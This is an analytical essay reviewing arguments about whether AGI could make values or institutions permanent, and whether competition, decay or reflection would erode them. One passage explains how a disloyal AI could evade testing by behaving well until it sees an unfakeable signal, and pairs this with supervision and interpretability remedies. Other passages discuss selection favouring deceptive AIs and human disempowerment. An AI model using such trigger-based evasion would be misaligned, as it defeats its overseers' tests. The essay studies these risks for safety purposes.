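The institution first needs to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals it intends. Finnveden and colleagues agree that nobody has solved it, but they think an institution without rivals would face an easier version. It would need to align only human-level systems, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban any unaligned AI that worked better. It could also tolerate some mistakes in edge cases. For example, an AI enforcing a weapons ban could classify some borderline devices differently from the ban's drafters, as long as it stopped all serious violations and rarely interfered with anything else.

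They think this version is probably solvable with enough time, but the institution may not get that time if others deploy powerful AI first. In that case, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge. Something might still become permanent, but it wouldn't be the values of whoever built the AI.

Alignment also has to last, and error correction can't guarantee that. It ensures that a program runs as written, but a program running perfectly can still learn something that changes its goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. An AI's might be too, in which case the institution would have no separate file of values to protect. The proposals in *AGI and Lock-in* therefore allow for the values of individual systems to drift, and aim to stop the institution's values from drifting with them.

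The simplest proposal is to reset an AI doing routine work to a well-tested state as often as possible. For a difficult decision, the institution would start fresh copies of the original judge and tell them only what they need to know. It could give each copy the evidence in a different order, or summarized differently, and then let the copies discuss the case. If their conclusions depended on the order, the institution would know not to rely on them.

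Frequent resets don't work for jobs that require long experience. An AI engineer might have to think about a problem for months. Finnveden and colleagues would have copies of the engineer that had spent much less time on the problem approve each new idea or design. These copies might not know whether every decision was right, but they could block anything catastrophic. The institution would also keep testing the engineer in simulated crises, including some it couldn't tell from real ones.

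A disloyal AI could get around such tests by waiting for a signal the testers can't fake. For example, it might behave well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The suggested remedies are to supervise any system that receives an unprecedented input, and to read its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this.

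All this is easiest if the supervisors are as capable as the systems they supervise. An institution that stopped improving its AI could keep them equally capable permanently. One that kept improving it would need weaker systems to approve stronger ones, perhaps by having many fast copies check each decision of a slightly more capable successor. Finnveden and colleagues only hope that this would work, but they still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing minds could be a moral catastrophe if those minds matter morally, but an unscrupulous institution might do it anyway.

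### Suppressing challengers

If loyal AI systems did all the essential jobs, people could no longer threaten the institution by refusing to do them. Challengers would have to do something actively harmful, which the institution could prevent by assigning an AI to watch each person. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, several times the average person's share of world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost about $880. They point out that the price of computation has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and that AGI could make the world much richer.

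Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such intrusive surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it, or from escaping into space and founding a rival. It wouldn't need to control what people thought if no change in public opinion could threaten it. It could even let people change its policies by voting, if its founders wanted that. They are most unsure about the threat of hacking. Centralised power might allow a single attack to do worldwide damage that would have stayed local in a more divided world.

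Natural disasters would be less of a worry. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that rate stayed the same, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. AI systems don't catch diseases, and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun.

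MacAskill thinks countries could use similar methods without any of them becoming dominant. Two countries might write a treaty, train an AGI to enforce it, and align all the military and police AI on both sides with the treaty. Each country would have to verify the other's systems, which would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now. Each would also have to be sure that the other wasn't hiding an army that followed different orders. If this worked, a lasting settlement might reflect a bargain between several powers, including some that had lost the race to AGI.

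### Rulers who don't die and successors who don't disagree

Death has regularly removed rulers who wanted to stay in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Biological rulers might also live indefinitely if AI accelerated medicine. But ageing may be a smaller obstacle than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Emulations of a human ruler could also turn on each other, since each would want to be in charge.

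MacAskill also expects people to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps eventually of their own children. A post-AGI dictator might not need surveillance if he had designed his subjects to support him. Even without a dictator, parents and companies could entrench the moral opinions of their time by making sure the next generation shared them. MacAskill worries that this could end moral progress if progress partly depends on each generation forming its views afresh.

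People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party member could make his loyalty irrevocable to prove his devotion. A long-lived ruler could fix his values in the same way. But a ruler who can edit his values precisely can also change them more easily than anyone can now. His values would be permanent only if he also gave himself a desire to keep them, or if someone else prevented further edits.

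Finally, MacAskill thinks technological progress would slow and eventually stop, because civilisation would have discovered nearly everything it could. At that point, which he calls technological maturity, no new invention could upset the existing order. But a ruler would first have to survive the period before maturity, when AI might compress centuries of disruptive inventions into a few years.

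### The condition for lock-in escape velocity

At first, the institution needs only enough of this technology to survive while it develops the rest. It could then use each period of security to obtain a longer one, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity." Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that the founders could build up stability gradually, learn from experience with AI, and put off deciding exactly which values to make permanent.

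How long this can continue depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the first period again lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the previous one, 17 periods last more than a million years in total and 37 last more than a trillion. In each row of the table, the risk of failure in the first period is 10%.

| Risk of failure in each period | Chance of passing a million years | Chance of passing a trillion years | Chance of lasting for ever |
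|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 17% | 2% | zero |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 70% | 65% | zero |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The institution can last for ever only if the risks from all the periods add up to a finite number. In the bottom row they add up to 20%. In the middle row the risk in each period is 10% divided by the period's number. That risk tends to zero, but the sum grows without limit, so the institution eventually fails. Since the universe may not support life for ever, a ruler would presumably be content with the middle row.

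These risks are harder to achieve than they look, because the periods keep getting longer. Even in the top row, the yearly risk has to halve from each period to the next. In the bottom row it has to fall by three quarters each time, so that the chance of failure in the tenth period, which lasts more than 5,000 years, is only 0.02%. The yearly risk can't keep falling like this if any part of it is fixed. If the institution eliminated every risk except a one-in-a-million yearly chance of some disaster beyond its control, it would have at best a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a trillion.

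MacAskill's argument doesn't establish how fast the risk would fall. A government that used ten years of security to get another twenty would show that it could reduce the threats it knew about. But later failures might come from threats nobody had noticed, and those could remain just as likely.

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that a group might first secure its position and only later fix particular laws or values. In a comment on the post, Jacob Watts objected that the argument holds the rulers' motives constant. A government may get better at staying in power each decade while its goals change. Escape velocity is therefore mainly an argument about regimes, and it applies to values only if the rulers have already committed their successors, or their own future selves, to the original values.

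### Would the institution rot?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson denies that immortality leads to stable values, pointing out that software is immortal too and yet "it consistently rots". He also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that the rest of its thinking couldn't affect. This is a good objection to the idea that an AGI would keep its goals just because it can't die. It is a weaker objection to *AGI and Lock-in*, which includes resets and supervision in case an AGI's values can't be separated from the rest of its thinking.

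Hanson's other objection is that the institution as a whole may decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he says that as programmers add features to large software systems or adapt them to new hardware, the parts gradually come to depend on each other. Each change makes the next one harder, until the owners usually throw the system away and start again. Legal systems also become more complex and harder to change, although someone occasionally simplifies them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Old firms tend to grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with very few firms tend to innovate less. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay like these or keep renewing itself like a competitive industry or a biosphere, and he leaves the question open.

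An AI institution could keep restoring itself from a clean copy, but this would restore only the AI. After 10,000 years, the institution would have an enormous number of rulings, machines and arrangements that relied on each other, and the restored AI would have to deal with all of them. It might be identical to the original and still be unable to repair the system without breaking something essential. An institution that allowed very little change would accumulate fewer of these problems but would become less able to respond to anything new.

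Rot may also limit an institution's lifespan less than Hanson's examples suggest. A firm with bad software can buy a replacement, and customers can leave a firm that has stopped improving. A dominant world government would have no competitors, so nobody could replace it if it became slow and wasteful. Hanson notes that even among firms, the death rate doesn't seem to depend on age.

Hanson himself has worried about a government that lasts too long. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* quotes his criticism of a proposal to prevent irreversible changes for centuries while people debate ethics. He warns that people would get used to a static world, and that the arrangement might continue forever if a small group could veto ending it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government using existing methods probably wouldn't last long, but that futarchy might do much better. Futarchy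 is his proposal for citizens to choose goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If the goal were to preserve the government while keeping residents happy, he thinks futarchy could be quite effective at preventing rivals.

So decay is a serious objection to the claim that an institution would pursue its values competently for millions of years, but a weaker objection to the claim that it would stay in power. Decay would still raise the chance of a fatal mistake, particularly in an emergency, although nobody has shown that it would make one inevitable.

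### Old goals in a changed world

Suppose the company's constitution forbids its AI to help anyone gain power illegitimately. Centuries later, a politician who is a digital person makes a million copies of herself before an election, and they all vote for her. Nobody had discussed such a case with the original judge. It might allow the votes if people tell it mainly about the copies' rights as individuals, and reject them if they tell it mainly about why she made the copies. Neither answer would clearly be value drift, because the drafters never settled how to count people who can be copied.

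Finnveden and colleagues recognise that an AI has to express its goals in terms of other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to the goals when those concepts change. Consulting many copies, as they propose, would reduce the influence of any one summary, but they admit that some arbitrariness might remain. If the copies kept disagreeing, the institution could choose a safe but less than ideal option and stop its AI systems from considering the question again. Even an incoherent set of values could then remain stable, as long as nobody investigated it.

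An institution could take the same approach to arguments like the one in Wei Dai's example. Wei Dai asked how the institution could possibly filter out every argument that exploited a flaw in its reasoning. Finnveden answered that it could be "unreasonably conservative", though he said this seemed like a bad idea. Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling philosophy. Wei Dai doubted that technology and philosophy could be kept so separate, since using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions about it.

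Wei Dai also argued that how much value lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was feasible. If the only workable method lost 99% of the value that the universe could have had, knowing it was feasible would tell us little. This objection still holds, but its strength depends on what the founders want. A dictator who wants to keep his family in office might accept a stagnant civilisation, but someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible needs new knowledge to do it, and would have to risk misunderstanding happiness along the way.

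Finnveden and colleagues also concede that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. Their claim that AGI could stabilise many different sets of values would then be false for those institutions.

### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. He described lock-in as a weak point of that argument and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied partly on Riedel's informal *Value lock-in notes* (2021). *AGI and Lock-in* later developed the case in much more detail, but it isn't an independent check, because Riedel is one of its three authors and parts of it began as an unfinished report of his.

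Karnofsky thinks technology could largely remove several causes of change, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural events and governments' limited ability to monitor what happens. He adds that elected governments currently try to improve people's lives, and might become more willing to prevent further change once little was left to improve. As an extreme case, he imagines digital people in a virtual environment that resets itself whenever some key feature changes. But he is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in, and believes most of what matters in his argument about this century would hold without it.

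His main reason for doubt is still competition between societies, since digital societies could threaten each other as human ones do. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the institution is dominant.

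## Whether competition between value systems would erode a settlement

The company with the constitution might never become dominant, or it might win and then leave room for others, for example by letting other countries govern themselves. In either case, its values would face competition. If people or AI systems with other values grew richer or copied themselves even slightly faster than those who shared the company's values, they could eventually outweigh the company, however large its early lead. A singleton could face a milder version of this problem, because its ministries and AI systems might compete for budgets, and those best at getting them would spread.

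### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose the holders of one set of values control 1% of the world's resources, and their resources grow faster than everyone else's, so the ratio between the two rises by 1% a year. To control 99%, they would need to raise that ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. This would take about 920 years (ln 9,801 / ln 1.01), or about 9,200 years if the ratio rose by only 0.1% a year.

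| Starting share | Yearly advantage | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 460 | 920 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| One millionth | 1% | 1,390 | 1,850 |
| One millionth | 0.1% | 13,800 | 18,400 |

People might not notice the change for a long time. A group that starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows 1% faster than the rest still has less than 3% after a century, and about 17% after three centuries. A group that starts with a millionth of the world's resources, 10,000 times less, takes only about twice as long as the first group to reach 99%.

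These calculations assume that the advantage lasts and that the economy has room to grow. If everyone else grew at 3% a year for 920 years, their economy would become more than 600 billion times larger. After 9,200 years it would be about 10^118 times larger, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A very small growth advantage therefore can't decide the outcome by itself, because growth has to stop before the advantage has compounded enough. After that, the faster group can gain share only by buying, persuading or conquering.

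AI could bring that point much closer. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in 30 years. In that time, a group that gained 1% a year on the rest would go from 1% of resources to about 1.3%. To reach 99%, it would have to gain about 36% every year. Fast growth would therefore protect an early division of resources from weak selection, though a group with a large advantage could still overturn it.

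### Copying the winning strategy

The example assumes that values affect growth. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano proposed as a default that they don't. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run first needs money, computing power, allies and security. People competing with it to secure flourishing lives need the same things, and their own AI systems could get them in the same ways. The two sides differ only at the end, when the AI turns its resources into paperclips. If people start with 90% of resources and copy whatever works, they should still have about 90% when they spend them.

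The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Competition over the future fits this proof much less neatly, since the competitors can have different aims, resources and weaknesses. Christiano acknowledged that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail in several ways.

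A settlement is more likely to survive competition between value systems with AI than it would be with humans alone. People who love leisure tend to work less and so earn less. Once AI systems do all the work, their owner's tastes need not slow them down. A monastery and a hedge fund could employ identical AI managers and earn identical returns. To keep up, the monastery would only have to reinvest its profits as readily as the fund does and put off spending them on prayer.

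Many people would rather spend their resources now than save them. Christiano accepted that they would lose influence, but saw this as a one-time adjustment, after which people who care less than average about the distant future would have less say over it. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing most of the universe's potential value, if people would have wanted on reflection to care more about the long term.

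Wei Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complicated for them to understand, especially if their AI deferred to their mistakes. Christiano replied that they wouldn't need to understand it. They could tell an AI to gather useful resources and leave people in control of the results, and the AI would work out which resources were useful. This requires people to have solved the alignment problem and to have AI about as capable as their rivals'.

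### Values that handicap their holders

Solving alignment would make it easy to build an AI with any chosen values, but holding those values could still be a competitive disadvantage. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that some values have competitive advantages because of their content.

His most extreme example is a value system that wants only to grow. He has called its holders locusts, though he regrets comparing them to pests. An AI that wants paperclips will eventually stop expanding and make them. A locust has no such plans, so it will burn a whole galaxy if that gets it to the next one 1% sooner. Everyone else wants to keep some of the galaxy for another purpose, so they can't fully copy the locusts without giving up what they were competing for.

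Less exotic values can be a handicap too. If the company's constitution forbids deception, its AI systems can't copy a rival that lies to regulators and customers. The most efficient political system may exploit its workers, and a company that cares about them would then have to fall behind or do something it considers terrible. The company may also have to look after human beings, who need air and food and can't be restored from a backup. A rival made entirely of software could threaten those people to extract concessions.

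Carlsmith also lists persuasion. Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits, and training an AI to recruit people would reveal which ones. People who stop to reflect may lose to people who don't, even if those who acted hastily later regret it.

Finally, some agents may grow faster because they put less effort into preventing value drift. Suppose two developers start with equal output, and each builds a new generation of AI as soon as the last one is ready, doubling its output each time. The reckless developer takes 12 months per generation. The careful one takes 13, because it spends a month checking that the new systems share its values. Over 30 years, the reckless developer completes 30 generations and the careful one fewer than 28, so the reckless developer ends up producing about five times as much.

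But the reckless developer may not get what it wanted, because after 30 unchecked generations its systems may care about something else entirely. Someone who only wants powerful successors, whatever they value, loses nothing by this. Empires have similarly had colonies break away and become influential. Competition might therefore favour values that are stable enough to pass on but not guarded so carefully that everything slows down, and a founder who insisted on exact preservation would be at a disadvantage.

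Carlsmith recognises that his examples are limited because he is free to imagine whichever rival would be hardest to beat. Some possible value system almost certainly has an advantage over the company's, but someone would have to create such a rival, and it would need enough resources to start growing. Values that handicap the company can also help it compete, since a company known for honesty may find it easier to borrow money and make alliances. Carlsmith is wary of taking comfort from the success of liberal societies, because the evidence covers only a couple of centuries and comes from economies that depended on the cooperation of human workers.

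### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith separates these handicaps from races that leave every party worse off. In an arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons because each fears the other. Both would rather spend the money on other things, so both would benefit from an agreement they could trust. Two civilisations might likewise waste resources racing to settle space when both would rather go slowly. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these problems, because everyone wants a solution and future technology should make commitments easier to trust.

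A locust, meaning an agent that enjoys the race itself, gains nothing from a mutual slowdown. Even if it is willing to bargain, it can demand a lot in return for slowing down, because only its opponent minds the waste that racing causes.

If the company and its rival are equally matched in an arms race, both may keep their share of resources but have little left to spend on anything except weapons. The company's values would survive but have little influence on the world. A treaty could restore that influence. If the rival has a competitive advantage, the company can lose its share as well, and the rival has no reason to sign a treaty.

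### Outcomes that nobody chose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example of competition changing how people live against their wishes. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land. When the two fought over territory, the farmers tended to win, and the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this, but nobody could have coordinated the whole world to prevent it. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

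Competition can erode a settlement even if no one intends it to. Digital minds could copy themselves and edit the copies to suit particular jobs. Employers might prefer minds that focused better, enjoyed their work more or were more afraid of doing it badly. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that unrestrained competition might eliminate much of what people value about life, and argued that preventing this might require a singleton. Assadi recounts an especially bleak case of Bostrom's in which the minds lose consciousness altogether because it doesn't help them compete.

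Dan Hendrycks made a related argument about AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that companies and armies would compete to hand work over to AI, and that the systems best at spreading would become the most common, even if they were selfish or deceptive. The error correction proposed in *AGI and Lock-in* wouldn't prevent this, because most of the variety among systems would come from developers deliberately releasing new models. Preventing it would require restricting which models they could release.

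*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. States and companies currently serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. People who have lost economic power then find it harder to defend their political power. Markets would still serve customers in proportion to their wealth, but most of the wealth might belong to machines or to organisations no longer accountable to anyone.

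Competition between value systems is a threat to a winner that leaves the economy to run itself. If the winner were a company, it might keep its headquarters, shares and constitution while every department gradually adopted whatever policy made the most money. Strategy-stealing is still a possible reply, since people who each owned some capital and had a loyal AI to manage it wouldn't need jobs to keep their influence. The disagreement is partly about whether ownership would survive once the owners contributed nothing.

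Selection may be stronger than modern life makes it look. Assadi points out that many countries keep practices that seem to hurt them economically, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suggests that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to catch up. Institutions that suit one economy have barely begun to spread when the economy changes again. If technology eventually stopped improving, the best-adapted institutions would have enough time to spread.

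MacAskill's argument that technological maturity would bring stability may hold for a ruler without rivals. It is weaker for a world with many competitors, where the lack of disruptive inventions would let small advantages accumulate for thousands of years.

Even then, competition wouldn't necessarily erase every trace of whoever came first. Animals still carry genes and body plans from hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition since. The best strategy often depends on what everyone else is doing, as with choosing which side of the road to drive on. If the first powerful AI systems established the contracts, protocols and property rules that later systems had to work with, some of those rules might last indefinitely, though the ones that lasted might not include anything the founders cared about.

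### Burning the cosmic commons

Most of the resources that civilisation could ever use are in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models what would happen if colonists competed for them without restraint. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build an economy and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary and that each colony picks its own strategy. He also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. He ignores differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis.

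Suppose each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds, of which two survive to found new colonies. The lineage doubles each generation, so it could grow more slowly in exchange for speed and still survive. One colony launches early, when it has resources for only 500 seeds. On average one survives, which is enough to keep the lineage going, and its descendants pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until no lineage can go faster without dying out.

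In Hanson's model, colonists at the frontier maximise their speed of expansion, which is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next divided by the time between them. The constraint is that each colony must found, on average, at least one colony that survives. At the frontier this average is exactly one, so however many seeds a colony launches, only one survives on average. Any colony that used its resources for something other than expansion would fall behind. Hanson expects few colonists to stay far behind the frontier, and any stragglers to be in a hurry to catch up. They would leave large amounts of resources unused.

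Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in 2012 that colonists needn't give up their values to keep pace. He compared a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives to one that only wants to expand. The first could expand at nearly full speed and create the happy lives after the frontier had moved on. Its probes would have to carry an AI and vast databases anyway, so an instruction about what to build later would add almost nothing to the load.

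If that instruction slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of 10 billion light years. Stars are usually several light years apart, so luck would matter far more than this delay. The delay would keep growing over an unlimited distance, but the expansion of the universe limits how far probes can travel by carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman added that digital error correction would make probes far less prone to mutation than animals are.

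Hanson agreed that a civilisation could do this if it controlled much of the early frontier and was patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else until the race was over. He thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Carrying values to another galaxy may take few resources, but keeping pace with Carlsmith's locusts, who burn galaxies for speed, may take many. If the happy civilisation had to burn nine out of ten of its galaxies to match them, and ended up with half of the territory, it would have only 5% of all the galaxies left to use. Shulman expected the burning to decline as the universe filled up, because speed is worth less when there are fewer places left to reach. How much would survive depends on how much extra speed burning a galaxy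 could give, which nobody knows.

Selection also requires many generations. *Space races*, a paper on how quickly civilisations could settle the universe, observes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, whereas settlement by long-range probes would involve only a few. Competition might then lead to quite different strategies. If most probes flew directly from our solar system to their final destination, faster and greedier lineages would have little time to emerge, and the mix of values at launch would matter much more.

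### Keeping the stars

MacAskill thinks such a launch could come soon after AI transforms the economy. In his essay for Forethought, he says a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

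Whoever was powerful when the stars were allocated could gain a permanent advantage without ruling anyone. If stars went to whoever reached them first, a company with a tenth of the world's launch capacity might claim about a tenth of them. In an auction, the richest bidders would get most of them. A committee might share them out according to some principle, and a mistake in that principle could last as long as the stars. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but MacAskill expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one.

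This relies on defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks space could be different, partly because technology might reach its limits while defenders still had the advantage, so no later invention would help attackers.

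Distance is the main reason to think that defenders would have the advantage. An attacker has to send its weapons across light years and slow them down on arrival, while the defender can draw on a whole star. If a small fraction of a star system's output can defeat any attack that a rival has the resources to launch, even a weak owner is safe. An owner who doubted that its defences would last for ever could also use up its resources before anyone arrived to take them.

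On the other hand, the most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge, so defenders would have to choose between safety and efficiency. Attackers might also be able to make a star explode or cause some other chain reaction. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It would be useless for conquest, but a single reckless group might be able to set it off.

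Carlsmith says people often tell him that defence would win in space, and he is surprised by how confident they are. In reply, one commenter put the chance at about 80% and estimated that ignoring locusts completely would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. Both figures are informal guesses that depend on weapons nobody has built.

Defence-dominance would also end only competition by force. An owner whose territory is impregnable can still sell it, or be persuaded by a neighbour to change its mind. Strong defences would protect every regime, including one that tortured its population, because outsiders would find it as hard to intervene as to conquer.

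### Agreements to limit competition

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a strong defensive advantage. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of these holds, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of all three failing at 12.5%. To get that chance below 1%, they would have to be almost 80% confident of each.

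The calculation leaves out Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that holders of different values can compete equally well. If they can, competition might continue indefinitely without changing whose values have influence. Someone who finds the assumption plausible should therefore put the risk lower than the calculated figure. Wasteful races would still be a concern, because they can ruin the outcome for everyone even if each side's share of influence stays the same.

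Agreements are easiest to reach before anyone has an advantage to protect. Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants behave in space would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. There are not yet any locusts, meaning colonists that value expansion above all else, to oppose an agreement. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else could agree not to create any, since all of them would lose out to locusts. The AI-enforced treaties that MacAskill imagines might make that promise credible.

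Such a treaty would have to be very thorough, because a group with a millionth of the world's resources could still overtake the rest in time, and a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light would be hard to catch. The signatories might have to control who could launch spacecraft, which AI systems people could build, and how fast anyone's population or industry could grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits of this kind, but they disturb him because a body with the power to enforce them could use it to suppress anything it disliked.

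In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson accepts that competition may eventually cause values to converge, but guesses that this would happen much faster under central organisations that could regulate competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they fear their own values would lose. On his view, trying to protect the first settlement from competition could produce the permanent central control that MacAskill hopes to avoid.

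### Competitors from elsewhere

Hanson argues in the same review that even a power that dominated our civilisation for a very long time would face competition in roughly a billion years from "grabby aliens", meaning civilisations that expand quickly through space. A treaty made on Earth would not bind them. A monopoly could therefore never be strictly permanent, but it could still last a thousand times longer than the million years that most of the calculations about lock-in cover.

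Carlsmith is less sure that we will encounter aliens. He thinks the simplest explanation for their apparent absence is that life is extremely rare, in which case there may be none within reach. Assadi sets the issue aside but notes Finnveden's point that the problem of competition would return every time civilisations from different planets met.

The effect of meeting aliens on the original settlement again depends on the balance between attack and defence. If defenders have a large advantage, aliens would limit our civilisation's territory but couldn't change what happened inside it. If attackers have the advantage, a civilisation that had prevented competition at home for a billion years might meet one whose members had been competing all that time. To defend itself, the first civilisation would have needed to maintain an army against an enemy it had never seen, while stopping that army's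 commanders from taking over.

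## Whether those in control would change their own values

Even if the company with the constitution has beaten its rivals and can defend itself against new ones, the constitution could lose its force if the people or AI systems in charge stopped wanting what it prescribes. They might revise their values after careful thought, in ways their earlier selves would have accepted. Their values might also drift unnoticed, or they might knowingly share power with people who want something else.

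A founder might tell her successors to promote human flourishing and hope they work out what that means. She gets what she wanted if they reflect well, but not if their values drift, and the successors may find it hard to tell which has happened. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse mention ideas so contagious that anyone who considers them will probably adopt them and then resist further change. A ruler who adopted such an idea would feel that a good argument had persuaded him.

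### Why rulers might converge

MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future. These readers expected the dictator to work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it. If they are right, the company and its worst enemy would eventually run the world in much the same way.

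One argument for expecting people's values to converge is that many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI could settle many such questions and point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once they saw them. Each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. Ethics may look intractable only because humans are bad at it; Bostrom has compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, gives a further reason to expect agreement, since good enough reasoners might all discover the same truths.

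History seems to offer some support for the idea that those in control would change their own values. Many countries have abolished slavery, and the World Values Survey finds that societies tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they grow richer. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think this trend has other plausible explanations. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could easily have gone differently, or because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that conform find it easier to trade and avoid war. A ruler without rivals would not face the kind of outside pressure that has sometimes changed values. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

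### Why reflection might drive them apart

People who agree today may do so because they haven't reflected for long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres they are still close together, whichever way each one went, but after 100 miles a one-degree difference in direction would put them nearly two miles apart. Almost everyone now wants better health and more wealth, which help with nearly any goal. Once people have plenty of both, someone who values pleasure might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfied desires might think such a life contains too few desires to be worth much.

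Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* raises a similar worry, starting from an argument about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, argues that an AI with slightly wrong goals would create a world with almost no value if it pursued them with enough power. Two goals may lead to the same choice among familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger set of possibilities, where the best option for one goal may be worthless for the other. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't limited to machines.

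Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, agree on most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Classical utilitarians might then disagree among themselves about which kind of pleasure is best. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect an AI's jumble of motives to become unpredictable as it reflects and resolves its inner conflicts. Human motives are also a jumble, so reflection might make them unpredictable too.

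Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wants paperclips. But he objects that "human values would converge" is a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has properly defended.

MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and argue that convergence is unlikely. If there are no independent moral truths, people have to reflect in whatever way they prefer. They must choose how far to trust their intuitions, how much to value simple theories, and how far they are willing to depart from their starting views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which physical structures produce the most pleasure and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had yet.

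MacAskill and Moorhouse require such precise agreement only because they think a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. Someone who thinks many different futures would be nearly ideal can accept much rougher agreement.

If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, people are more likely to agree about them but may not act on them. The truth might seem bizarre to them. On some theories, a person can sincerely believe that something is wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. On others, moral beliefs always motivate, so people have a reason to avoid learning moral truths that would require them to give something up.

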